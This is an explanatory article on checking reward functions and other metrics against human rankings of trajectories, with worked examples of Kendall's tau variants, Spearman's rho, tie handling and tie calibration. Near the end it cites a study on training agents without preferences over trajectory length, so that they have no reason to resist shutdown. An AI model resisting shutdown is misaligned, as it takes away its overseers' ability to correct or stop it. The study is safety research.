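# Checking a formal metric against human rankings of trajectories: what rank correlation shows and where it misleads

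## What does it mean to check a metric against human rankings of trajectories?

Rank-based validation tests a rule that scores behaviour. A researcher records a number of runs by an agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated car, ranks them by score, and measures how closely that ranking matches a human ranking of the same runs. The result is usually a single number. The standard measures are Spearman's rho (introduced by Charles Spearman in 1904), Kendall's tau (introduced by Maurice Kendall in 1938), and pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order. These general statistical tools matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, because somebody has to specify those rewards and can easily get them wrong.

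A *trajectory* is the record of one run: the sequence of states that the agent passed through and the actions that it took. A *formal metric*, or simply a metric, is a defined rule that assigns a number to each trajectory. The most familiar one comes from a *reward function*, a rule that scores every single step. The step scores add up to the trajectory's *return*, and the sum usually includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

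return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

A trajectory with three steps worth one point each has a return of 3 without discounting, and of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with γ = 0.9. Trajectory A ranks above trajectory B if A's return is larger, and the two tie if their returns are equal.

To produce the *human ranking*, people watch the trajectories and either arrange them from best to worst or judge them two at a time. A complete ranking of n trajectories implies a judgment on each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking ten trajectories gives 45 judgments. Judgments made separately on each pair may not fit any ranking, because someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

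Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three robotics reward models, neural networks that take in a video of a robot and a written instruction and output a reward for each frame. The human data came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators set a real robot a task, let several control programs attempt it with their identities hidden, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. For every task, the researchers ranked the attempts by a model's total reward and compared that ranking with the one from the evaluator's scores. On simple picking and placing, the models put 72 to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the evaluators did. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard with an eraser, the figure was 52 to 62%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

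Tian and colleagues chose this design over Value-Order Correlation, another rank correlation common in their field. Value-Order Correlation takes one expert video and compares the predicted values of its frames with their order in time. This measures whether a model registers progress through a task. It involves no human judgement of quality and no comparison between runs, so a robot that moves an object to the right place but knocks over a bowl on the way can still look fine.

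The procedure is older than these models, and the metric need not be a reward function. *A Perceptually-Validated Metric for Crowd Trajectory Quality Evaluation* (Cabrero Daniel, Marques and colleagues, 2021) introduced a score for the realism of simulated pedestrians. The score starts at 1 and subtracts weighted penalties for 21 features, such as walking speed, collisions and sharp turns. Each penalty grows as the feature departs from its values in recordings of real crowds. The researchers sorted five-second clips into four quality levels by score, then showed pairs of clips side by side to 66 people with no expertise in crowd simulation, who picked the more realistic clip in each pair. Participants agreed with the score on 55% of pairs comparing the lowest level with the next one up, and on 75% of pairs comparing the lowest with the highest.

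### Why researchers compare orders and not raw scores

Human judgements of quality have no agreed unit. An evaluator can give one robot run 60 points and another 80, but nothing guarantees that a colleague's 60 means the same thing, or that the step from 40 to 60 is as large as the step from 60 to 80. Tian and colleagues used such scores only to order the runs within a task. The same problem arises with utilities, the numbers that theorists use to express how good an outcome is for someone. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a utility function usually has meaning only up to translation and rescaling, so it describes the same preferences if every value is multiplied by a positive constant and increased or decreased by another constant.

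Comparing raw numbers would therefore partly test the metric against an arbitrary choice of scale. If a person gives four trajectories the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the two rankings are identical. But the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the marks and the scores is only 0.82, because it measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Taking the logarithm of the metric's scores raises the correlation to 1 without making the metric any better at telling good behaviour from bad.

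Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as doubling them, cubing them, or taking logarithms of positive scores, preserves the order of every pair of trajectories. Any coefficient that depends only on order therefore keeps its value.

However, the transformation has to act on the trajectory's total, because changing the reward for each step can change the ranking. Suppose one run has two steps worth 3 points each and another has five steps worth 1 point each. Without discounting, the returns are 6 and 5, so the short run ranks higher. Adding one point to every step makes the returns 8 and 10, which reverses the order because the longer run receives the extra point more times.

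### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The best-documented version of this check for reward functions is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They intended it for cases where a domain expert can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a reward function, so an engineer who does not know the domain writes it instead. TAC measures how closely the engineer's draft reproduces the expert's preferences.

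The expert gives a verdict on each pair in a set of trajectory pairs, and the engineer computes a second verdict on each pair from the returns under the draft reward function and its discount factor. A pair is *concordant* if the two verdicts order the trajectories the same way and *discordant* if they order them in opposite ways. TAC is Kendall's tau-b on these counts, which corrects for ties. Without ties, it equals the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs. It ranges from −1, when every pair is discordant, to 1, when every pair is concordant. The expert does not have to judge all possible pairs, since the calculation uses only those that have a verdict.

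TAC does not need a *ground-truth* reward, meaning a reward function already known to be correct. Several earlier measures compute the distance between a candidate reward function and the true one. They work well for measuring how much a modified reward departs from an established one, but they are of little use to someone designing a reward for a new task, who doesn't have the true one. TAC instead uses the expert's preferences, which an expert can give by watching trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues also compare TAC with an earlier method that uses human preferences but reports only whether misalignment exists. TAC's graded score lets an engineer see that one flawed reward function is closer to the expert's preferences than another. The paper acknowledges that the coefficient can mislead the design if the stated preferences do not reflect what the expert believes.

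Their worked example concerns a car. In one trajectory it drives safely to its destination, with a return of 10. In another it stays parked, with a return of 0. In another it crashes, with a return of −50. The example adds a gamble, a way of driving that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. TAC can rank such probability distributions over trajectories as well as single ones, by their expected return, which here is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function thus yields the order

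success, gamble, parked, crash

while a person would probably choose

success, parked, gamble, crash.

Four items make six pairs. Five pairs are concordant and one, gamble and parked, is discordant, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Once the list includes the gamble, applying an increasing function to the returns can change the ranking. If we double all the negative returns, the crash counts −100. Success, parked and crash stay in the same order, but the gamble's expected return becomes 9 − 10 = −1, which puts it below the parked car and raises TAC from 0.67 to 1. The gamble moves because its expected return depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and doubling only the negative returns changes those distances.

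Muslimani and colleagues accordingly prove a narrower result. In the infinite-horizon setting, where no trajectory ever ends, TAC stays the same if one multiplies the reward by a positive constant and adds another constant. Unlike the runs of two and five steps above, all trajectories in this setting are equally long, so the added constant shifts every return by the same amount. They prove a similar result for potential-based shaping, a bonus that engineers add to speed up learning. Shaping assigns a value Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. Along a trajectory these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(starting state). Trajectories with the same start therefore shift equally and keep their order. Trajectories with different starts can shift by different amounts, and Muslimani and colleagues show how to construct a Φ that reverses a preference. Anyone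 computing TAC on shaped rewards should therefore compare only trajectories that begin in the same state, or trajectory distributions with the same distribution of starting states.

A published TAC value does not always measure agreement with a person. For their user study, Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories from the task's own performance measure. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the judgments of one of its authors, who watched 148 pairs of video clips from a simulated moon landing and picked the better clip in each. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses no human reference for its TAC values. It compares reward functions learned by several methods with the simulator's known reward function, on trajectories from training, and the values range from about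 −0.01 to 0.88. These values show how well a method recovers a reward that somebody has already written, but not whether people would endorse the resulting order.

### Formal metrics that could face the same test

The same procedure can be applied to metrics other than rewards. MacDermott and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, a measure of how far a system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts its actions better than a uniform random guess does. The measure allows for imperfect optimisers by using whichever level of competence best predicts the system's actions.

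MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that can step left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its choices has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. To test the measure against people's judgments, a researcher could show them recordings of several mice and ask which ones seem more intent on the cheese. People would have to rank policies (the rules by which agents choose their actions) or batches of recordings from each policy, because the score describes a pattern of choice. MacDermott and colleagues show how to estimate the score from a set of trajectories.

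Such a ranking could reveal real disagreements. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure gives systematic avoidance of a utility function the same score as systematic pursuit. The paper points this out and describes a signed version that would give the avoiding mouse a negative score. People asked about pursuit of the cheese would presumably not rank the two mice equally.

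Another candidate is the C-score, from a forum post titled *A universal score for optimizers*. It takes the fraction of an agent's available actions that would have turned out at least as well as the one it chose, and converts that fraction to a logarithmic scale on which rarer success scores higher. For example, if an agent picks a number from 1 to 10, its utility is that number, and it picks 8, then three of the ten actions are at least as good. If it plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs have a total at least as high, so its score goes up although it has shown no more skill. The post presents this as a paradox. A commenter objects to the score for a different reason, comparing an agent that takes 0.9 from options worth 0, 0.9 and 1 with one that takes 0.1 from options worth 0, 0.1 and 1. Both took the second-best of three options, so their C-scores are equal,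 but the commenter finds the first agent plainly the better optimiser. A reply in the same discussion calls them equally good. Human rankings could show which intuition is more common, though they might also show that neither is.

### Three coefficients for data without ties

Let there be n trajectories and suppose that neither the metric nor the human ranks any two of them equal. The number of pairs is N = n(n − 1)/2. Write C for the number of concordant pairs and D for the number of discordant ones. Every pair is one or the other, so C + D = N, and

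pairwise accuracy = C / N

tau = (C − D) / N

Substituting D = N − C in the second formula gives tau = (2C − N)/N, and therefore

tau = 2 × accuracy − 1.

On untied data, tau and accuracy carry the same information on different scales. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and tau from −1 to 1, and when the two orders are unrelated, accuracy averages 0.5 and tau averages 0. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting robot rewards from images, gives the same figure but wrongly calls the pairs "consecutive", although its formula sums over all pairs.

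Converting accuracy to tau is useful because the same result can sound better on one scale than on the other. If the robot reward models' totals contain no ties, their accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing corresponds to a tau of 0.44 to 0.54, and their accuracy of 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use corresponds to a tau of 0.04 to 0.24. Cabrero Daniel and colleagues describe the crowd score's agreement with viewers as high, but the best result, 75% agreement on the easiest comparisons, is a tau of 0.5, and the worst is a tau of 0.1.

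Spearman's rho works with positions. Number the trajectories from 1 to n in the human order and again in the metric's order, and let d be the difference between a trajectory's two positions. Rho is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of positions, and without ties it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Rho also runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated orders. No formula converts it into tau, since orders with the same tau can differ in rho. This makes results hard to compare across papers, because current work on robot rewards uses all of these measures. *Robometer* (2026) reports a version of tau. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports rho against human preference ratings on 1,000 test cases. Its model reaches 0.42 when it scores each run alone and 0.55 when it compares runs in pairs, and the paper treats 0.50 as the conventional threshold for a strong correlation.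 A rho of 0.55, a tau of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.55 represent three different levels of agreement.

### Five trajectories and two metrics

Suppose a person ranks five trajectories from best to worst as A, B, C, D, E. Metric 1 orders them B, A, C, E, D, and metric 2 orders them C, A, B, D, E.

| Trajectory | Human position | Metric 1 position | d² | Metric 2 position | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
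| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 6 |

There are ten pairs. Metric 1 reverses (A, B) and (D, E). Metric 2 moves C above A and B, so it reverses (A, C) and (B, C). Each metric has eight concordant and two discordant pairs, so both have an accuracy of 8/10 = 0.8 and a tau of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

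The two metrics have different rho values. For metric 1, rho is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and for metric 2 it is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Metric 1 moves four trajectories by one place each, while metric 2 moves two trajectories by one place and one by two places. Because rho squares each difference in rank, the two-place move counts as much as four one-place moves.

The sum of d² is always twice the total distance between the members of the discordant pairs, measured in places in the human ranking. Metric 1 reverses A and B, which are one place apart, and D and E, also one place apart, so its sum is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Metric 2 reverses A and C, which are two places apart, and B and C, which are one place apart, so its sum is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. Rho is therefore a weighted tau, in which each pair's weight is how many places apart its members are in the human ranking. The ten pairs in the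 example have a total weight of 20. Metric 1 gets 18 of the 20 right, a weighted accuracy of 0.9, so its rho is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Metric 2 gets 17 right, a weighted accuracy of 0.85, so its rho is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7.

Rho has an advantage when people can barely tell neighbouring trajectories apart but are sure about those far apart in the list. A reversal of distant trajectories is then better evidence that the metric is wrong, and rho gives it more weight. Tau is easier to interpret: it is the probability that the two orders agree on a randomly chosen pair minus the probability that they disagree.

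### What the coefficients leave out

All three coefficients ignore the size of score differences. In the formula for tau, each pair contributes only the sign of its difference. The coefficients are the same whether Metric 1 scores B at 10 and A at 9.99, a near tie that a small revision could reverse, or B at 1,000 and A at 10. Soft-TAC, the version of TAC that Muslimani and colleagues built in 2026 for training reward models, does take size into account. Training needs a function that changes smoothly, so they replaced the sign of the difference in returns with a smooth curve that gives small differences less weight than large ones. As the curve gets steeper, it approaches a step function, and Soft-TAC approaches TAC.

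The loss matters because an agent that maximises expected return responds to the sizes of returns. In the car example, the reward function ranks the three certain outcomes as the person does, with success above parked and parked above crash, so tau is 1. It would be 1 whether the crash return was −50, −5 or −5,000. Yet the agent's choice between staying parked and driving with a 10% risk of a crash depends on the crash return. The two options have the same expected return when 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (crash return) = 0, which gives a crash return of −90. Any milder penalty makes the risky drive the better choice under the reward function, and no ranking of the three certain outcomes can show whether the penalty is that mild.

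The coefficients also ignore how serious an error is. In the ranking of five, suppose that A and B are two equally acceptable deliveries, D is a package left undelivered, and E is a collision with a pedestrian. Metric 1 makes one trivial error and one grave one, and each lowers tau by 0.2. A further metric, with the order A B E C D, has two discordant pairs, like metric 2, and the same accuracy of 0.8, tau of 0.6 and rho of 0.7. An engineer who wants the single best run gets the person's favourite from this further metric, but only the person's third choice from metric 2. If the engineer wants to discard the worst run instead, metric 2 correctly ranks E last, as the person does, while the further metric ranks D last.

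Some researchers add another measure to compensate for this. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares the success rates that a learned simulator predicts for several robot policies with their real-world success rates. Along with rho and tau-b, it reports the mean maximum rank violation, which accounts for the size of the real performance gap when the predicted ranking gets a pair wrong. Swapping policies that succeed 20% and 90% of the time is therefore penalized much more than swapping policies at 70% and 71%. This works because success rates share a common scale. A human ranking alone gives only an order, so a researcher who wants to weight errors by their severity has to collect information about the size of the gaps separately.

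## How should ties be counted?

The formulas so far treat every pair of trajectories as concordant or discordant. In most real data, some pairs are neither, because the person, the metric or both rank the two trajectories equal. Ties can outnumber the ordered pairs, and the same data can then give a coefficient of 0.56 or 1, depending on how the formula counts ties.

Many ties come from coarse rating scales. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) compared automatic scores for language models' answers with the ratings of three evaluators, who marked each answer from 1 to 3. Averaged over the English tasks, 56% of pairs of answers had equal human ratings. Even if the evaluators had used all three marks equally often, about a third of the pairs would have tied. On one task, every answer had a human rating of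 1, so every pair tied.

Metrics differ widely in how often they tie. In the same study, GPT-4, a language model that rated the answers on the evaluators' scale, gave tied scores to 52% of pairs. ROUGE-L, which measures how much text an answer shares with a reference answer, tied 36%. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the two texts, tied 10%.

Whether a reward function ties two runs can depend on discounting. Suppose it gives one point for completing the task and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, every successful run has a return of 1 and every failed run a return of 0, so all successes tie. With γ = 0.99, a run that succeeds on its 100th step has a return of 0.370 and one that succeeds on its 101st step has 0.366, so the faster run ranks higher even if people don't care about a one-step difference.

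Other ties reflect a real judgment. Someone who watches two runs in which a robot puts a cup in the right place may think them equally good. Muslimani and colleagues allow for this in the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient by letting the expert judge two trajectories equal. A tie on a three-point scale is more ambiguous, since the rater may prefer one of two trajectories that both deserve a 2. A metric that breaks such a tie may be right, but the coefficients cannot distinguish a hidden preference from indifference.

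### The tie-adjusted formulas

With ties, the N pairs fall into five groups: the C concordant pairs, the D discordant pairs, T_m pairs that only the metric ties, T_h pairs that only the human ties, and T_b pairs that both tie. The main versions of tau, and the related coefficient gamma, all have C − D in the numerator but divide it by different amounts:

tau-a = (C − D) / N

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_m) × (C + D + T_h))

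tau-c = 2 × (C − D) / (n² × (k − 1)/k)

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau-a, Kendall's original formula, includes tied pairs in the total number of pairs. Tau-b, which Kendall added in 1945, divides by the geometric mean of two counts: the pairs that are untied in the human ranking and the pairs that are untied under the metric. Alan Stuart's tau-c, from 1953, uses the number of trajectories n and the number of distinct values k on whichever side, human or metric, has fewer of them. Leo Goodman and William Kruskal's gamma leaves out every tied pair.

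Pairwise accuracy needs a rule for how much a tie is worth. If every tie earns a credit w, then

accuracy = (C + w × (T_m + T_h + T_b)) / N,

where w is 0, ½ or 1. With half credit, accuracy equals (tau-a + 1)/2, so the conversion for untied data still works. With no credit or full credit it fails.

For Spearman's rho, tied trajectories share the average of the positions they occupy. Two trajectories tied for second and third place both get 2.5. Rho is still the Pearson correlation between the two lists of positions, but the shortcut formula based on the sum of d² is no longer exact.

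### Ten trajectories and a metric with two values

Suppose a person ranks ten trajectories from best to worst without ties. A metric gives the person's top five a score of 1 and the bottom five a score of 0. The 5 × 5 = 25 pairs with one trajectory from each half are all concordant. The metric ties the ten pairs within the top half and the ten within the bottom half. So C = 25, D = 0, T_m = 20, and the other two groups are empty.

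| Measure | Calculation | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 25/45 | 0.56 | Correct minus reversed pairs, as a share of all pairs |
| Tau-b | 25/√(45 × 25) | 0.75 | The same difference, relative to how many pairs each side orders |
| Tau-c | 2 × 25/(100 × ½) | 1.00 | The same difference, relative to the most that two values allow |
| Gamma | 25/25 | 1.00 | How reliable the metric is on the pairs that it orders |
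| Accuracy, no credit | 25/45 | 0.56 | The share of all pairs that the metric puts in the human order |
| Accuracy, half credit | 35/45 | 0.78 | The expected share correct if a coin toss breaks each tie |
| Accuracy, full credit | 45/45 | 1.00 | The share of pairs that the metric does not reverse |

Rho, with average positions of 3 for the top half and 8 for the bottom half, is 0.87.

All of these values are correct, and the one to use depends on the metric's purpose. If an engineer only wants to discard the worse half of the runs, the metric does this perfectly, and gamma or tau-c reflects that. If the engineer wants the single best run, the metric ties five candidates, and a random choice among them finds the person's favourite one time in five. Such ties lower tau-a and accuracy without credit, but these values don't show where in the ranking the ties are.

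A tau-b of 0.75 is also the highest value that any two-valued metric can reach on ten fully ranked trajectories. The maximum for a particular metric depends on how it divides the trajectories. For example, suppose a collision detector gives a 0 to the worst trajectory, the only one with a collision, and a 1 to the other nine. It orders only nine of the 45 pairs, all correctly, so gamma is 1, but tau-a is 9/45 = 0.20, tau-b is 9/√(45 × 9) = 0.45 and tau-c is 18/50 = 0.36. A researcher who used tau-b to compare this detector with a mediocre continuous metric could reject the detector only because it is coarse.

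Gamma has the opposite weakness, because a metric can get a higher gamma by giving equal scores to pairs it would probably put in the wrong order. Even when ties aren't introduced for this purpose, a high gamma can come from few pairs. The collision detector's gamma of 1 is based on only 9 of the 45 pairs. Anyone who reports gamma should therefore also report how many pairs it was computed from.

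### One name for two formulas

Papers often report "Kendall's tau" without naming the version. The Python library SciPy returns tau-b by default and offers tau-c as an option. It has no separate tau-a because both of the others reduce to tau-a when there are no ties. An unlabeled tau is therefore tau-b if it came from SciPy's default, but it may well be tau-a if it came from hand-written code that counts pairs.

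The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient has the same ambiguity. Muslimani and colleagues defined it as tau-b. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use the name for a formula based on tau-a. Their system asks a language model to write many candidate reward functions for a racing game, keeps the candidates with the highest coefficients, and trains agents only on those. The reference preferences come from a vision-language model, a model that takes in video as well as text, and it has to pick one of the two agents in every pair. If P is the number of pairs on which the reward function agrees with these choices, out of |D| pairs in total, the coefficient is

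(2P − |D|) / |D|.

Without ties, this coefficient is the same as tau-a and tau-b. But if a reward function gives two clips the same average reward, the result depends on how the code turns equal rewards into a preference. For the two-valued metric above, counting each tie as half an agreement gives P = 25 + 10 = 35 and a coefficient of 25/45 = 0.56. If the code treats every tie as a preference for the second trajectory listed, the 20 tied pairs can all be right or all be wrong, depending only on the order of listing. P can then be anywhere from 25 to 45, and the coefficient anywhere from 0.11 to 1. Muslimani and colleagues' formula gives 0.75 on the same data.

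Average rewards over long clips are rarely exactly equal, so ties may seldom arise in the racing study. They are more likely with a reward function that gives reward only for rare events, because many clips will contain none.

Forced choices also affect the human rankings. Suppose a person considers five of ten runs equally good and the other five equally bad, but must name a winner in all 45 pairs. The answers reflect a preference on 25 pairs and are arbitrary on the other 20. A metric that matches every real preference will, on average, match half of the arbitrary answers, which gives an expected coefficient of 0.56. If the person could declare ties, a metric with the same two levels would have a tau-b of 1.

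### Giving credit for correct ties

No version of tau adds to its numerator when the human and the metric agree that two trajectories are equal. For example, suppose a person considers two of four trajectories good and the other two bad, with no preference within either group. Metric A has the same two levels. Metric B puts the good trajectories above the bad ones but also ranks the two within each group. Both metrics have four concordant pairs. Tau-a is 4/6 = 0.67 for both, even though A matches the human judgments exactly, and gamma is 1 for both. Tau-b is 1 for A and 4/√(4 × 6) = 0.82 for B, but the difference comes only from its denominator.

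In 2023 Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed a more direct solution for machine translation, a field that has compared automatic scores with human ratings for many years. They count a correctly predicted tie as a success:

tie-aware accuracy = (C + T_b) / N.

Metric A now scores 1 and metric B scores 0.67. A pair tied in only one of the two rankings, the metric's or the humans', gets no credit, so the two-valued metric scores 0.56 on ten fully ranked trajectories.

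Data in machine translation evaluation have much the same structure as a set of trajectories. Several systems translate the same sentence, and a human and the metric each score every translation. Researchers compare translations only within a sentence, just as a robotics researcher might compare policies only on the same task, and then average the correlation coefficients across all sentences.

This averaging can inflate a metric's result when the metric gives every item in a group the same score. For such a group, tau-b and the Pearson correlation require dividing zero by zero, so software returns "NaN", short for "not a number", and a researcher may drop the group. Say a metric has a tau-b of 0.8 on one task, 0.7 on another and −0.3 on a third, for an average of 0.4. If it instead gives all trajectories in the third task the same score and the researcher drops that task, the average rises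 to 0.75. Someone who wanted a high result could use constant scores wherever the metric was likely to do badly. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag called the underlying fault the NaN problem. Tie-aware accuracy avoids this problem because it has a value even when every score is equal.

### Choosing a threshold for a tie

Tie-aware accuracy puts continuous metrics at a disadvantage because they almost never produce two equal scores. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore added *tie calibration*, which counts a pair as a tie if its two scores differ by less than a threshold ε. The procedure tries different values of ε and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

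Suppose a metric gives the two good trajectories above 0.90 and 0.88 and the two bad ones 0.40 and 0.37. With ε = 0, it orders all six pairs and gets four right, an accuracy of 0.67. The differences within the groups are 0.02 and 0.03, and the smallest difference between the groups is 0.48. Any threshold between 0.03 and 0.48 ties the two pairs within the groups but not the other four, so accuracy rises to 1. A threshold above 0.53 ties every pair and lowers accuracy to 2/6 = 0.33. The search has to try only one value between each neighbouring pair of observed differences, because accuracy stays the same between them.

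Calibration uses the same human ratings to pick the threshold ε and to compute the accuracy. Each metric gets the threshold that best fits those ratings, so its accuracy will tend to be higher than on new data. Twelve trajectories form only 66 pairs, yet they allow up to 67 different thresholds. A researcher can avoid this bias by fitting ε on one set of ranked trajectories and computing accuracy on another.

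Deutsch, Foster and Freitag fitted a separate threshold for each task, but when the human ratings on a task all tie, the best threshold can be as wide as the metric's whole range, which makes every pair a tie. To avoid this, Doostmohammadi and colleagues fitted a single threshold for each metric on the data from all tasks. The thresholds were 0.061 for ROUGE-L, 0.133 for BERTScore, and zero for GPT-4, whose scores already tied about as often as the evaluators' ratings. A single threshold is less likely to overfit any one task, but they still fitted it on the data they used to test the metrics.

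Calibration also changes what counts as a poor result. A metric that gives everything the same score gets every human tie right and every ordered pair wrong, so its tie-aware accuracy equals the share of human ties. Since calibration can choose a threshold wide enough to tie everything, no metric can fall below that share on the data used for fitting. In Doostmohammadi and colleagues' English tasks, this floor is about 0.56. BERTScore reached 0.66, and GPT-4 reached 0.81 with a reference answer and 0.62 without one. The 0.62 is not much better than a constant score would achieve, although it would look modest but useful against a baseline of 0.5.

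The effect is stronger in translation data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) lists tie-aware accuracies for 26 automatic metrics on English-to-German translations, ranging from 0.429 to 0.542. Two of the metrics are controls that give all translations of a sentence the same score. Both have an accuracy of 0.429, so about 43% of the pairs of translations must have tied in the human scores. BLEU, an old measure of word overlap, has 0.431. Random scores without a threshold would get about 0.29, since they would order half of the remaining 57% of pairs correctly. Calibration alone would raise that to at least 0.43.

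### What translation researchers adopted and what they criticised

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition for translation metrics, used tie-calibrated accuracy to evaluate metrics on individual translations in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it also dropped the Pearson correlation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual translations. The result on individual translations depends partly on how the evaluation counts ties.

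For whole systems, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how statistically certain each difference is. A system's score is an average over many translations, so two systems almost never tie. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), which introduced the measure, therefore ignores ties between systems, but calls ties between individual translations "an entirely different matter". Ties are likewise rare between two policies' average returns over hundreds of runs, but common between the returns of two single runs.

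*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites 2024 work by Perrella and colleagues as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable. Dilanni and Deutsch, the latter of whom helped invent tie calibration, object that tie-aware accuracy still ignores the size of score differences. In the scheme behind their data, a minor error usually takes one point off a translation's score and a major error takes off five. Under tie-aware accuracy, a pair of translations that differs by one minor error counts as much as a pair that differs by 25 points.

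They tested the consequences with another control, a metric that uses only the translation, not the source text, so it can measure fluency but not whether the meaning is right. Tie-aware accuracy ranked it 6th of the 26 metrics, while Dilanni and Deutsch's alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, ranked it 16th. For each pair of translations of the same sentence, Pairwise Difference Pearson takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. It then pools the pairs from all sentences and computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences.

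A further test, on English-to-German data from 2023, included second and third rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. One would expect a human to predict another human's scores better than an automatic metric does. The alternative ranked the two rounds 1st and 2nd, but tie-aware accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics.

They also built artificial metrics that each detect one category of error perfectly. Under tie-aware accuracy, these metrics' results correlated more strongly with the number of errors in a category (a rho of 0.66) than with the average severity of those errors (0.30). Under the alternative, they correlated more strongly with severity (0.74) than with number (0.40). A translation metric can therefore do well on tie-aware accuracy by detecting frequent, minor errors.

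This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody knows the true ranking of the 26 metrics and the argument assumes, reasonably, that the fluency control should do badly. The alternative is also more sensitive to a single extreme score. Its main problem for trajectories is that it needs human scores whose differences are meaningful. An expert who only ranks trajectories or compares them in pairs doesn't provide such scores, but tie-aware accuracy can still be used.

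WMT's approach to ties may still change. In the error-based scheme, two translations without errors both score zero and tie. For 2026, WMT lists detecting error-free segments as a separate task from predicting quality scores. Tests of trajectory metrics could be divided similarly, with one checking whether a metric separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones and another checking how it ranks the unacceptable ones.

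### When two trajectories are incomparable

A tie usually means that two trajectories are equally good, but a person may also decline to rank them because each is better in some respect and the person has no settled way of weighing the two. Suppose a robot clears a table quickly but scratches it in run P, and clears it slowly without scratching it in run Q. Someone who can't say which run is better doesn't necessarily think they are equal.

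Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define this distinction precisely in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They study agents that are meant to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. In their terms, an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. They apply the same definition to people, so someone who picks X 60% of the time lacks a preference between the two. By this definition, asking about a pair only once cannot reveal a missing preference, because one answer doesn't show whether the person would always give it.

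A missing preference can take two forms. A person who is *indifferent* considers each option at least as good as the other. A person with a *preferential gap* considers neither option at least as good as the other, so their preferences are incomplete. The two differ when one option improves slightly, which decision theorists call a sweetening. If a person is indifferent between runs P and Q, any run they prefer to Q must also be one they prefer to P. With a gap, at least one improvement or worsening of an option still leaves the person without a preference.

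Thornley and colleagues illustrate this with agents that collect coins in a small grid. In one grid, the agents chose randomly between a long and a short trajectory when each had a coin worth 1. In another grid, they consistently chose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but chose randomly between the better long trajectory and a short one with a coin worth 1. The more valuable coin improved the long trajectory without making it preferable to the short one. Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for the two grids, so no single agent has yet shown the full pattern, but they expect that an agent trained on both would.

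A researcher can run the same test on a human ranker. Let Q+ be a version of Q that is ten seconds faster, and suppose the person prefers Q+ to Q. If the person still can't choose between P and Q+, the missing preference between P and Q was probably a gap rather than a tie.

No metric that counts only exactly equal scores as ties can match these three verdicts. If P and Q have equal scores and Q+ scores higher than Q, then Q+ also scores higher than P. The best such metric gets two of the three pairs right, for a tie-aware accuracy of 0.67, and the highest possible tau-b is 1/√2, or 0.71. Even a metric that agrees with all of the person's preferences cannot reach 1 on either measure. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also rests on the assumption that human judgments are transitive, which these verdicts violate. If P equals both Q and Q+, then Q and Q+ should be equal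 too.

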